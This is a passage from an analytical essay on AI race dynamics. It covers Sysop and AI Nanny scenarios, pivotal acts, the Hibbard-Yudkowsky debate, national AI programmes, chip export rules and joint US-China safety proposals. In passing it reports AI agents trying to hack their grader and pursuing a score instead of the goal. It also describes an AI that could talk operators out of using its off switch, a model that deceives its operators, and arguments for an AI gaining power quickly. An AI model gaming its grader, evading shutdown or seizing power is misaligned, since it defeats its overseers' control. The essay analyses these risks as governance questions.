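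AI companies today use huge amounts of computing power to adjust billions of numbers automatically until a model performs well, and nobody writes the model's reasoning by hand. Although this method does not breed programs, it has the features that worried him. The tenfold estimate is therefore least reliable for the kind of AI that companies now build. Ferguson counts about five serious competitors, which is well within the range Yudkowsky considered survivable, provided that all five take Friendliness seriously. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious.

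### What the winner would do

If a careless project could finish second and still cause a catastrophe, the project that finished first would have to stop it somehow.

In 2001, Yudkowsky's best guess was the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operators who run computer networks. A Friendly superintelligence would act as something like an operating system for the solar system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned unless they used it to hurt someone. Anyone who tried to turn their share into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an error message. Everyone alive could choose to stay on Earth or move their mind into a computer, with a six-billionth of the solar system to live on.

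He wanted a single system because he thought a world of many independent superintelligences would not last. Most might be good, but new ones would keep appearing, and one of them would eventually attack the rest. Perfect defences would prevent this, but a ruler behind them could torture trillions of inhabitants and nobody could get in to help.

Yudkowsky stressed that the AI, not its programmers, would choose this outcome, and only if it predicted good results. It would leave many independent civilisations alone if that turned out to be better. But he saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to gain power as fast as it could. He argued that power corrupts people because our ancestors gained an evolutionary advantage from abusing it, a history that an AI does not share.

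Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought nobody had any idea how to build a Friendly superintelligence, and proposed an "AI Nanny" to give humanity more time. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies, help to end disease and scarcity, and avoid anything a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which humanity would have had time to design properly. A 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would prevent superintelligence permanently.

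Goertzel thought the nanny would be easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence because strong inhibitions would stop it from changing its goals or quickly becoming more intelligent. That removes one difficulty, but the goals still have to be right at the start, since the nanny would control the world's robots for two centuries. Goertzel answered "Oops" to an imagined question about what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw just after switching it on.

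By 2022, Yudkowsky was discussing a narrower task, now known as a pivotal act, which is one large action that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. His example was to use an AI to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that companies use to train AI. The AI would not have to govern anybody or know what humanity ultimately wants, but it would have to do one very dangerous job without causing a disaster. In a passage from *AGI Ruin* that Critch (2022) quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky argues that nothing milder would work. He says that an AI that writes good arguments on Twitter is harmless but would not prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later, while an AI strong enough to stop every other laboratory would also be strong enough to be dangerous.

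### Why rivals would see a bid for world control

Suppose a charity in Norland announces that its AI will soon disable every dangerous AI project on Earth. Sudland cannot check this promise any better than China could check an American one. Even if the charity is sincere and competent, Sudland will lose its own AI programme, and perhaps the ability to defend itself against Norland. Sudland therefore has strong reasons to sabotage the charity, steal its work or rush to finish first. The charity's lack of an army would do little to reassure Sudland, because Norland's army could seize the AI just before it is ready.

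Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to this view in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether Yudkowsky's institute intended to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked, who except governments could make other projects use its design?

Goertzel admitted that the nanny's makers might secretly program it to obey them alone. He argued that they would have good reason not to, because people who suspected them would probably capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor safeguard, as it gives the makers a reason to seem honest and gives outsiders a reason to torture honest makers too. His other suggestion, that an open, international and democratic project should build the nanny, is much better. But he conceded that this would take more cooperation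 between powerful governments than existed in 2011, and that the alternative was for one party to install the nanny without asking anybody.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. He opposes plans for a team with a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He argues that other laboratories would hear of the plan, fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and hurry to carry out their own version. The team would also need staff willing to violate property law and national borders, and the head of such a company would have to wonder whether one of them might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it for a different idea of the greater good.

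Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world. In a pivotal process, several companies and states would design, build and install the parts separately, so nobody would have to trust a single group and the world would change piece by piece.

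Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. Another commenter thought a pulse device would in practice be a kind of missile, and wondered whether the network would fire one into China or Russia.

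Critch is more convincing about how rivals would react. A state that installs its own devices knows what they do and can refuse to switch them on, so it has less reason to attack. But it could also refuse in order to protect a dangerous project of its own. Yudkowsky is right that someone would eventually have to overrule such a state or leave a gap in the defences. Critch claims only that a many-party process is safer and more practical to attempt, not that it will succeed.

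### Hibbard's challenge and Yudkowsky's

Hibbard had been arguing with Yudkowsky about politics since 2003. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he accepted that well-meaning individuals would make the breakthroughs, but did not think they would control the results. The most powerful AI would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Wealthy organisations would buy, copy or seize the research and give their AI their own values, with companies seeking profit and governments seeking political and military power. He believed that only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could make these organisations serve everybody.

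Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger was accident. He argued that giving an AI any values at all would take deep understanding. Anyone who lacked that understanding would lose control of the AI whatever they had intended, so people who fought over an AI's values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Someone who had it could just as easily give the AI values that represented everyone, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would do something "so small and mean" as seek power.

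This reply depends on skill and goodwill going together. Norland's obedient AI shows that they need not go together, so a competent and selfish project could succeed.

Yudkowsky then asked Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of regulation had yet managed to do so. On 29 May 2003, Hibbard proposed that any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15, must start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

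Most of his answer was about enforcement. In the stricter version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. He observed that chips are far more widespread than the factories that make them, so governments could require every powerful chip to stop working in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Police could recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project involves many people, some of whom will quarrel or accept a bribe. Treaties would forbid military use, with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. In the looser version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced them that the AI obeyed the rule.

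Yudkowsky objected to the goal because an AI that wanted to see happy faces could drug everyone or fill the world with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would seem to work well until it was strong enough to do this. He added that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard replied that an intelligent AI would learn what happiness involves, including family life, freedom and useful work. He said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. On Congress, he said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

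Yudkowsky was right about the goal. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but an AI following the rule would care about only the sound. Systems that learn from a score sometimes pursue the score itself, as the agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident did when they tried to hack their grader. But this doesn't refute Hibbard's enforcement plan, because a government could inspect chips and license projects under a better rule. His figure is badly out of date, since a single high-end AI chip can now perform about 10^15 operations per second. His idea of controlling AI through the few factories that make its chips has held up very well, and the United States already limits which chips China can buy.

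Goertzel, who followed the debate, thought the main disagreement was about speed. In his reply of 26 May 2003, Hibbard quotes him as contrasting people who expect one AI to improve itself suddenly after a radical insight with those who expect true AI to arrive gradually. If an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable in a week, voters and inspectors will be too late, and the outcome depends on who built it. If the change takes years, they have time to act. Progress since 2003 has been gradual enough for governments to respond, which favours Hibbard's view, but that doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

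### What became of the plan

Hibbard was also right about who would build the most capable AI. The organisations that took the lead could pay for enormous data centres, which a small charity could not afford. Yudkowsky had hoped that the best researchers would run the most advanced projects and bring an understanding of Friendliness with them. Many talented people who worried about safety did join the leading projects, but as employees of companies that had to raise billions.

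Several of those companies began with a version of his argument. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to be the one to develop AGI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reasoning that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have developers who cared about safety at the front. This is selective support applied to a company, which means choosing the developer you trust and helping it to win. But the founders of each new company trusted themselves more than the existing leaders, so acting on the argument kept adding competitors to the race. In Yudkowsky's terms, that moves the world from ten projects towards a hundred.

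The Singularity Institute abandoned its plan. It gradually turned from building an AI to studying the mathematics that a safe one would need, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2020 it reported that its main research effort of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, which is a form of the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2001.

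In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research underlies today's models, asked safety-minded employees to abandon the companies' version of the plan too. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He rejected the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each American company's claim that it must do so before the others because only it would use the technology morally. He wrote that no company and neither country was ready to build such AI safely. He also wrote that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with the main goal of releasing the next model.

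He did grant that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. For example, Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, after almost seven years at a charitable funder, where he spent much of his time studying the risks of advanced AI (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Few jobs come closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001, and nobody can do this one from outside a company that trains such models. If Carlsmith and people like him left, the company would still give its model a character, but people who cared less about safety might choose it.

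That answer is stronger for someone whose work changes what the company builds than for someone who only hopes to have influence one day. People can also stay without being content with the race. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning their colleague Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned that September. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among those who stayed, who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own work as safely as possible. They may also have found it hard to judge the question impartially, since Anthropic's sale of shares to the public has made many of them rich, as CBS News notes in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

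People who leave can continue safety research elsewhere. Benton went to METR, which independently evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. Bengio invites others to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says it exists to put safety ahead of commercial goals. That makes it the closest thing to the 1990s-style independent laboratory that the Singularity Institute wanted to be. It is also far better funded, with C$300 million awarded by Canada and Germany in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*.

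Even so, the leading companies spend more than that on a single data centre. Bengio writes that LawZero is running its own race to avoid losing control of AI, and that it lacks time and people. An independent project of this size is unlikely to build superintelligence first. It can still protect people if the companies adopt its methods, or if somebody slows them down until it finishes.

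## The view that a leading state should fund Friendly AI beside its military programme

Governments have the money that independent projects lack. In 2010 McGinnis proposed that the United States pay civilian scientists to develop Friendly AI while its armed forces went on building AI weapons. By Friendly AI he meant AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. Plans for a state-led effort have since grown from modest research grants to programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and most set nothing aside for safety. Whether any of these plans would protect people depends largely on how long the United States can stay ahead of China.

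### Why McGinnis wanted the government to pay

McGinnis started from military competition. American forces had ten Predator drones in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and he thought robots might do most of the fighting within 25 years. No government would give up such a useful technology alone. If the United States did, he argued, rogue states would have even more to gain from developing AI. The world would also lose the protection of the United States, which he thought had the strongest reason to keep the peace because it profits most from peaceful trade.

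McGinnis argued that an agreement to give up AI would fail because nobody could check it. Building a nuclear bomb takes large facilities and a short list of technologies, yet inspectors could not stop North Korea from doing it. AI research could take many routes and be done in a college or a garage. Bill Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath, as doctors do, not to work on AI that might displace humanity. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they didn't share Joy's fears, that governments would not let their scientists keep the oath, and that private industry would pay people well to break it. Even a scientist who meant to keep it could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI. Regulation would therefore end up "empowering the worst nations on earth".

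He concluded that the government should support the kind of AI it wanted. He thought the greatest problem with advanced AI would be its indifference to people. Programmers could correct this by making AI weigh human values if they had a reason to take the matter seriously, and he thought public money would give them one. He also expected AI to help governments judge other fast-moving technologies, such as biotechnology, by warning of dangers that people would otherwise notice too late.

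The idea that advanced AI could be built in a garage has held up poorly. The most capable models now need data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so a limit on the largest projects would be easier to check than McGinnis assumed. His point about military incentives has held up much better.

### Grants, prizes and rules

McGinnis admitted that officials did not know enough to tell researchers what a Friendly AI must do. If Congress required every advanced AI to have an off switch, for example, a company could comply by installing a working switch, even if its AI could talk operators out of using it.

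A prize avoids this difficulty if anyone can see who has won. In 1927 Charles Lindbergh won $25,000 for flying non-stop between New York and Paris, and the judges only had to confirm that he had landed. Friendly AI has no such clear test of success. McGinnis thought the government had no clear definition of the finished product, and perhaps none of a useful halfway point either.

McGinnis preferred to copy the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research by having panels of scientists choose among projects that other scientists propose. For Friendly AI, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would look for projects that both advance AI and include suitable safeguards. Suppose one team offers a program that plans twice as fast as existing ones, and another offers a slower planner that asks a person before doing anything it can't undo. The panel could fund the second team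 without defining Friendliness in general. McGinnis wanted the programme to start small and cheap, and to grow only if it got results.

McGinnis went further than Yudkowsky's institute, which had mostly wanted governments to stay out. He agreed with the institute about regulation, but thought Friendly AI might need public money to gain enough momentum to beat less friendly versions.

If the resulting AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help people guard against other AI. It might, for example, find flaws in a power grid's software so that engineers could repair them before a hostile AI became able to exploit them. This role is far more modest than that of the Sysop or the AI Nanny, because people would still decide what to do with the AI's advice. It would also protect them less, since it wouldn't stop anyone from building a hostile AI.

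However, a small grant programme cannot keep a head start in computing power over companies that spend billions on it. Its researchers could still produce safety methods, but the companies and the armed forces would have to choose to use them. Peer review also makes a head start harder to keep, because scientists judge one another's work by reading it, and results published in Boston reach Beijing the same day. Sharing safety results is welcome because it can make Chinese AI safer too, but McGinnis wanted his panels to fund projects that make AI both safer and more capable, and publishing those results could also make Chinese AI more capable.

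### From grants to a Manhattan Project

Three much larger plans appeared in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*. A year later the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science and which officials also compared to the Manhattan Project.

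| Programme | Who runs it | Who pays | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis's grants | Panels of scientists choose civilian projects | US government | No fixed share, but every project needs safeguards |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | US government, with the leading laboratories merged | Congress, in the trillions of dollars | No stated share |
| Amodei's entente | A coalition of democracies, working closely with AI companies | Not stated | No stated share |
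| USCC's programme | The executive branch, through contracts with companies | Congress, amount not stated | None; the recommendation omits safety |
| Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | Federal agencies and industry | No stated share |

Aschenbrenner thinks companies cannot keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Their employers might have the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing, which sells stealth jets only to the government but sells airliners commercially. He also argues that a weapon this powerful should be controlled by an elected government and subject to its courts, because a chief executive who commanded it could overthrow both.

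He makes the usual safety argument for merging rival companies, which is that a single project can "spend some of our lead" on safety without asking competitors to do the same. He admits he isn't confident a government would handle this competently, but he thinks a handful of start-ups would probably do worse.

McGinnis kept Friendly AI in civilian hands, but Aschenbrenner would make it part of a defence project. Safety researchers could then work on the most capable AI in the country, which outside grant-holders may never see. However, they would answer to the commanders who are waiting for that AI. If they found that a military model deceives its operators, they would report it to someone with a deadline to meet, whereas a university scientist could publish the result.

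The USCC's simpler recommendation included multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence supply. A factory with one electrical transformer ready would have to send it to a DX-rated data centre even if a hospital had ordered first. Reuters reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. The commission's definition of AGI included systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. It recommended a programme to acquire such a system but did not mention controlling it, the problem McGinnis wanted the government to fund work on.

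In Amodei's entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supplies, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to apply pressure through military superiority and to offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that support it. He hopes that even the worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and take the offer. He has since called for slowing the most advanced development. In January 2026 he also set a limit on the strategy, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises as using AI only in ways that don't make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

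The Genesis Mission is the only one of the larger plans that exists. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have added $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft bill offers at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has also had to deny reports that his office diverts other research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

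The Department of Energy counts 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes a dozen of the larger ones, including a simulated fusion device, new electrochemical methods for extracting rare-earth elements and an assistant for running particle accelerators. None of the twelve is about making AI itself safe. Genesis is therefore closer to McGinnis's second reason for public support than to his first, because the second is that AI helps people understand everything else.

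Federal money for safety comes through other channels. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on how AI systems reach their answers, how to keep them under control and how to make them harder to trick. It gave the lead to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and named no budget. The programme most like the one McGinnis described is probably Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, through which the National Science Foundation and private donors awarded $10.9 million in peer-reviewed grants in 2023, about a fifteenth of what the twelve Genesis projects received. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, has revived the wider argument in *Preparing for Launch*, which urges the United States to speed up beneficial and defensive technologies because AI won't by default neutralise the risks it creates.

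### How long a lead lasts

A lead leaves enough time for safety work only if it lasts longer than the work does. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. For example, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, just over four months later. Aschenbrenner's example of a hard decision is whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, and two such delays would use up six months of the average seven-month lead.

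Public models may understate the American lead, since companies can use their strongest systems internally before selling them. Once a model is on sale, however, competitors can copy it, which closes much of the gap. A Chinese laboratory can put millions of questions to an American model, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones, a technique called distillation. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models perform close to the best, and that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, laboratories that depend on copying will find it hard to overtake the Americans, but an American company can't pull far ahead of them by working harder unless it also stops selling its best models, which most investors would dislike.

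A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a rival could end a state's lead overnight by stealing the file. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how a national project could protect itself, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or software inside them. This claim is hard to test from outside, but even a more cautious assessment of the laboratories' security makes a secret lead of several years look unlikely.

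Computing power is the part of the American lead that a thief cannot copy, because running a stolen model takes chips and training its successor takes more. The USCC judges in its 2026 annual report that the gap in available computing power between the United States and China remains significant, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers are improving but still trail Nvidia. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

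### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (reported by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based, or whose parent is based, in China or another listed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia already rents 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. It has 90 days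 to get a licence before it risks losing access to American chips. Moving half of them to a linked data centre next door wouldn't help, because the rule counts linked centres together, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence to import such chips at all, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies based in the United States.

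Moonshot, the laboratory behind Kimi K3, could be among the companies affected. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that Moonshot, DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Suppose a laboratory releases a major model every six months, each bringing six months' worth of progress, but would need a year for each without rented chips. If American companies kept their pace, a seven-month lag would grow to thirteen months after a year without those chips. The extra six months would be a substantial gain for anyone hoping to use a lead for safety work.

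Chinese laboratories may keep more computing power than this example assumes. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and rent foreign chips to answer users' questions. It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the US remote-access rule came out, so suppliers are taking the rule seriously.

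American courts could also weaken the rule. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and it had backed a bill to give itself authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. The law firm WilmerHale raises both points in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the department's own announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

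### The race as seen from China

Chinese leaders object to one country setting the terms for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei's entente is a plan by foreign governments to cut off China's supply of chips until they are strong enough to make China stop competing.

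Chinese commentators also doubt the evidence behind American alarm. In August 2026 the USCC warned that China was gathering data from its factories and robots that no American company could collect from the internet, which could give China the lead in software for robots, including military ones. The news site Guancha accused the commission of hype and headlined its article, roughly, "China has every advantage, so we must do it too". It quoted Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, and that Chinese officials therefore see risk and little benefit in letting company executives speak frankly to its members. The commission's delegation had complained of a cold reception in China a few weeks earlier, but refusing to meet its members does not correct any mistakes they have made.

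China's leaders are mobilising the state as well. In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI through a "new whole-nation system", the party's term for concentrating national resources on a strategic technology. That September Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. McGinnis was therefore right that American restraint alone would not end the competition. But American chip controls strengthen China's case for self-reliance. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has good reason to buy from Huawei even if Huawei's chips are worse, and the sales help Huawei improve them. The controls may extend the American lead for some years but shorten it later.

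### Objections to seeking a lead

A country that announces a crash programme gives its rivals a reason to start one. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb project within weeks of Hiroshima, although Soviet scientists had been working on it for years. Supporters of a national AI project can answer that China is competing anyway, so the United States would lose safety as well as its lead by holding back. This is a good reply to people who want America to stop, but some programmes provoke rivals more than others. A secret military project to build superintelligence threatens everyone outside it, while published grants for civilian safety research threaten nobody. McGinnis's own plan includes AI weapons that rivals would want to match.

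Critics also argue that securing one country is not the same as securing the world. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on research by Sears into why great powers fail to deal with threats to all of humanity, and argues that Aschenbrenner puts national security first, as those powers do. In 1946, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed international control of atomic energy, but neither would accept the other's terms. The essay also argues that Aschenbrenner gives too little thought to a pause and is too pessimistic about working with other countries.

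Aschenbrenner proposes that democracies share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively, and that other countries give up their superintelligence projects in return. He compares this with the bargain under which most states gave up nuclear weapons for help with nuclear power. But that bargain let the Soviet Union and China keep their bombs, whereas this one would require China to rely on an American promise that nobody could enforce. The magazine Current Affairs doubts that the United States deserves such trust, and criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when his own country had just invaded another. Amodei's rule about how democracies should use AI partly answers this criticism, but it would reassure more people if a court or treaty could hold governments to it.

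In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argues that the strategy is bad even for the United States. Nobody knows how to control AGI, so the country that won the race would lose control of the AGI it built. A supporter of the entente would reply that this is why the most careful country should lead. That reply holds only if care is enough to keep AGI under control and the leading country really is careful.

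Competition gives a government project a reason to be less cautious. A president who hears that China is three months behind will find it hard to approve a three-month delay, and a project that exists to win will tend to promote people who deliver on time. Aschenbrenner replies that separate companies face the same temptation and nobody can overrule them. The Manhattan Project partly supports him. Before testing a bomb, its physicists stopped to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and satisfied themselves that it could not. They could do this because they understood the physics well enough to get an answer. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers, so a government in a hurry could treat an unclear result as permission to continue.

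McGinnis's separate grants would let some researchers work outside the military timetable. They would be useful even if the American lead proved short, because a rival that won the race could also use the published methods. But a grant panel has no power to stop an unsafe project. If the commanders ignored its findings, the safety and weapons programmes would continue side by side.

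## The view that rival states should develop safe AI together

Supporters of joint development argue that rival states have a common interest in building safe AI together. An accident with superintelligence would endanger both sides, and a safety programme in one country does little to prevent an accident in another. Because only one side gains from being first, competing states may cut corners to avoid losing, which neither would have to do if they worked together.

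The example of two imaginary states, Norland and Sudland, shows how strong this interest could be. They are level in a race to build AI, and their hurry creates a 20 per cent chance of an accident that ruins both. Each therefore has a 40 per cent chance of winning safely and a 40 per cent chance of losing to the other. If they built the AI together, shared control equally and took long enough to cut the risk of an accident to 5 per cent, each would have a 95 per cent chance of an equal share. A government would have to value sole victory much more than an equal share to prefer the race.

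The case for joint development is weaker if Norland is well ahead, because it would be giving up a likely victory. It is also weaker if Sudland can join the project while keeping a secret one at home. The main proposals handle these problems differently, and what they would pool ranges from research papers to all of the world's most advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who governs | Who holds the model | Who may leave | Military programmes outside |
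|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Each state governs its own part | Each developer keeps its own | Anyone, at any time | Continue |
| Knowledge in return for restraint | The two states, perhaps with an agency's help | The leader | Either side, but the race resumes | The leader's continue; the laggard gives up the most advanced AI |
| Joint US-China laboratory | Both governments | Both, in separate versions | No stated rule | Continue, with the same underlying AI |
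| "CERN for AI" | A council of member states | The laboratory, unless it publishes the model | Any member, after giving notice | Continue |
| MAGIC, a world monopoly | Its member states | The consortium alone | A leaver would break the monopoly | Must give up advanced AI |

### Safety research that rivals can share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries would be safer if Soviet weapons had them, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for AI research that would be similarly safe to share. They worry that joint work could make everyone's AI more capable, help a rival catch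 up, reveal other national secrets or give a partner the chance to commit sabotage.

Research on verification does well by these standards. It develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a claim need not reveal anything beyond the claim. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what inspections revealed by letting members fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Rivals are also more likely to trust a tool they designed together. A partner might still hide a flaw in the tool that lets false claims pass, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

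Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. The danger is political, because states often use international standards to favour their own companies and could do the same with a safety standard.

Shared computing centres are riskier, since a machine that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Joint testing can be riskier still. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, testers need to know how the grid is vulnerable. They also need to get the model to perform as well as it can, and the methods for doing this can also improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that language models solve many more problems when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. Testing whether a model makes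 false statements reveals much less.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of these topics but not their benefits, and the safest topics to share do little by themselves to make an AI Friendly. Inspectors could measure exactly how much computing power a laboratory used without learning anything about its AI's goals. Research on those goals is harder to share because it often also makes AI more useful. For instance, training models on human ratings of their answers made them safer and also made them better products. The best argument for starting with verification is that every larger agreement would need it.

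American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety. However, most American safety papers have no foreign authors, and a government can forbid joint research whenever relations deteriorate.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leading state could also share its technology to persuade a rival to leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when such a deal would hold without anyone to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building bombs.

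In the model, two states accumulate discoveries until one of them reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the balance between them. Neither knows in advance how many discoveries this will take. Research sometimes causes accidents, which hurt both states no matter who caused them. The deal works as follows:

1. The leader carries on with its research, and the laggard stops.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same.
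3. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the deal ends and they race from then on.
4. The leader reaches transformative AI first and does not share that final discovery.

The lagging state gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and the leading state no longer has to fear being overtaken. Having only one state experiment also reduces accidents.

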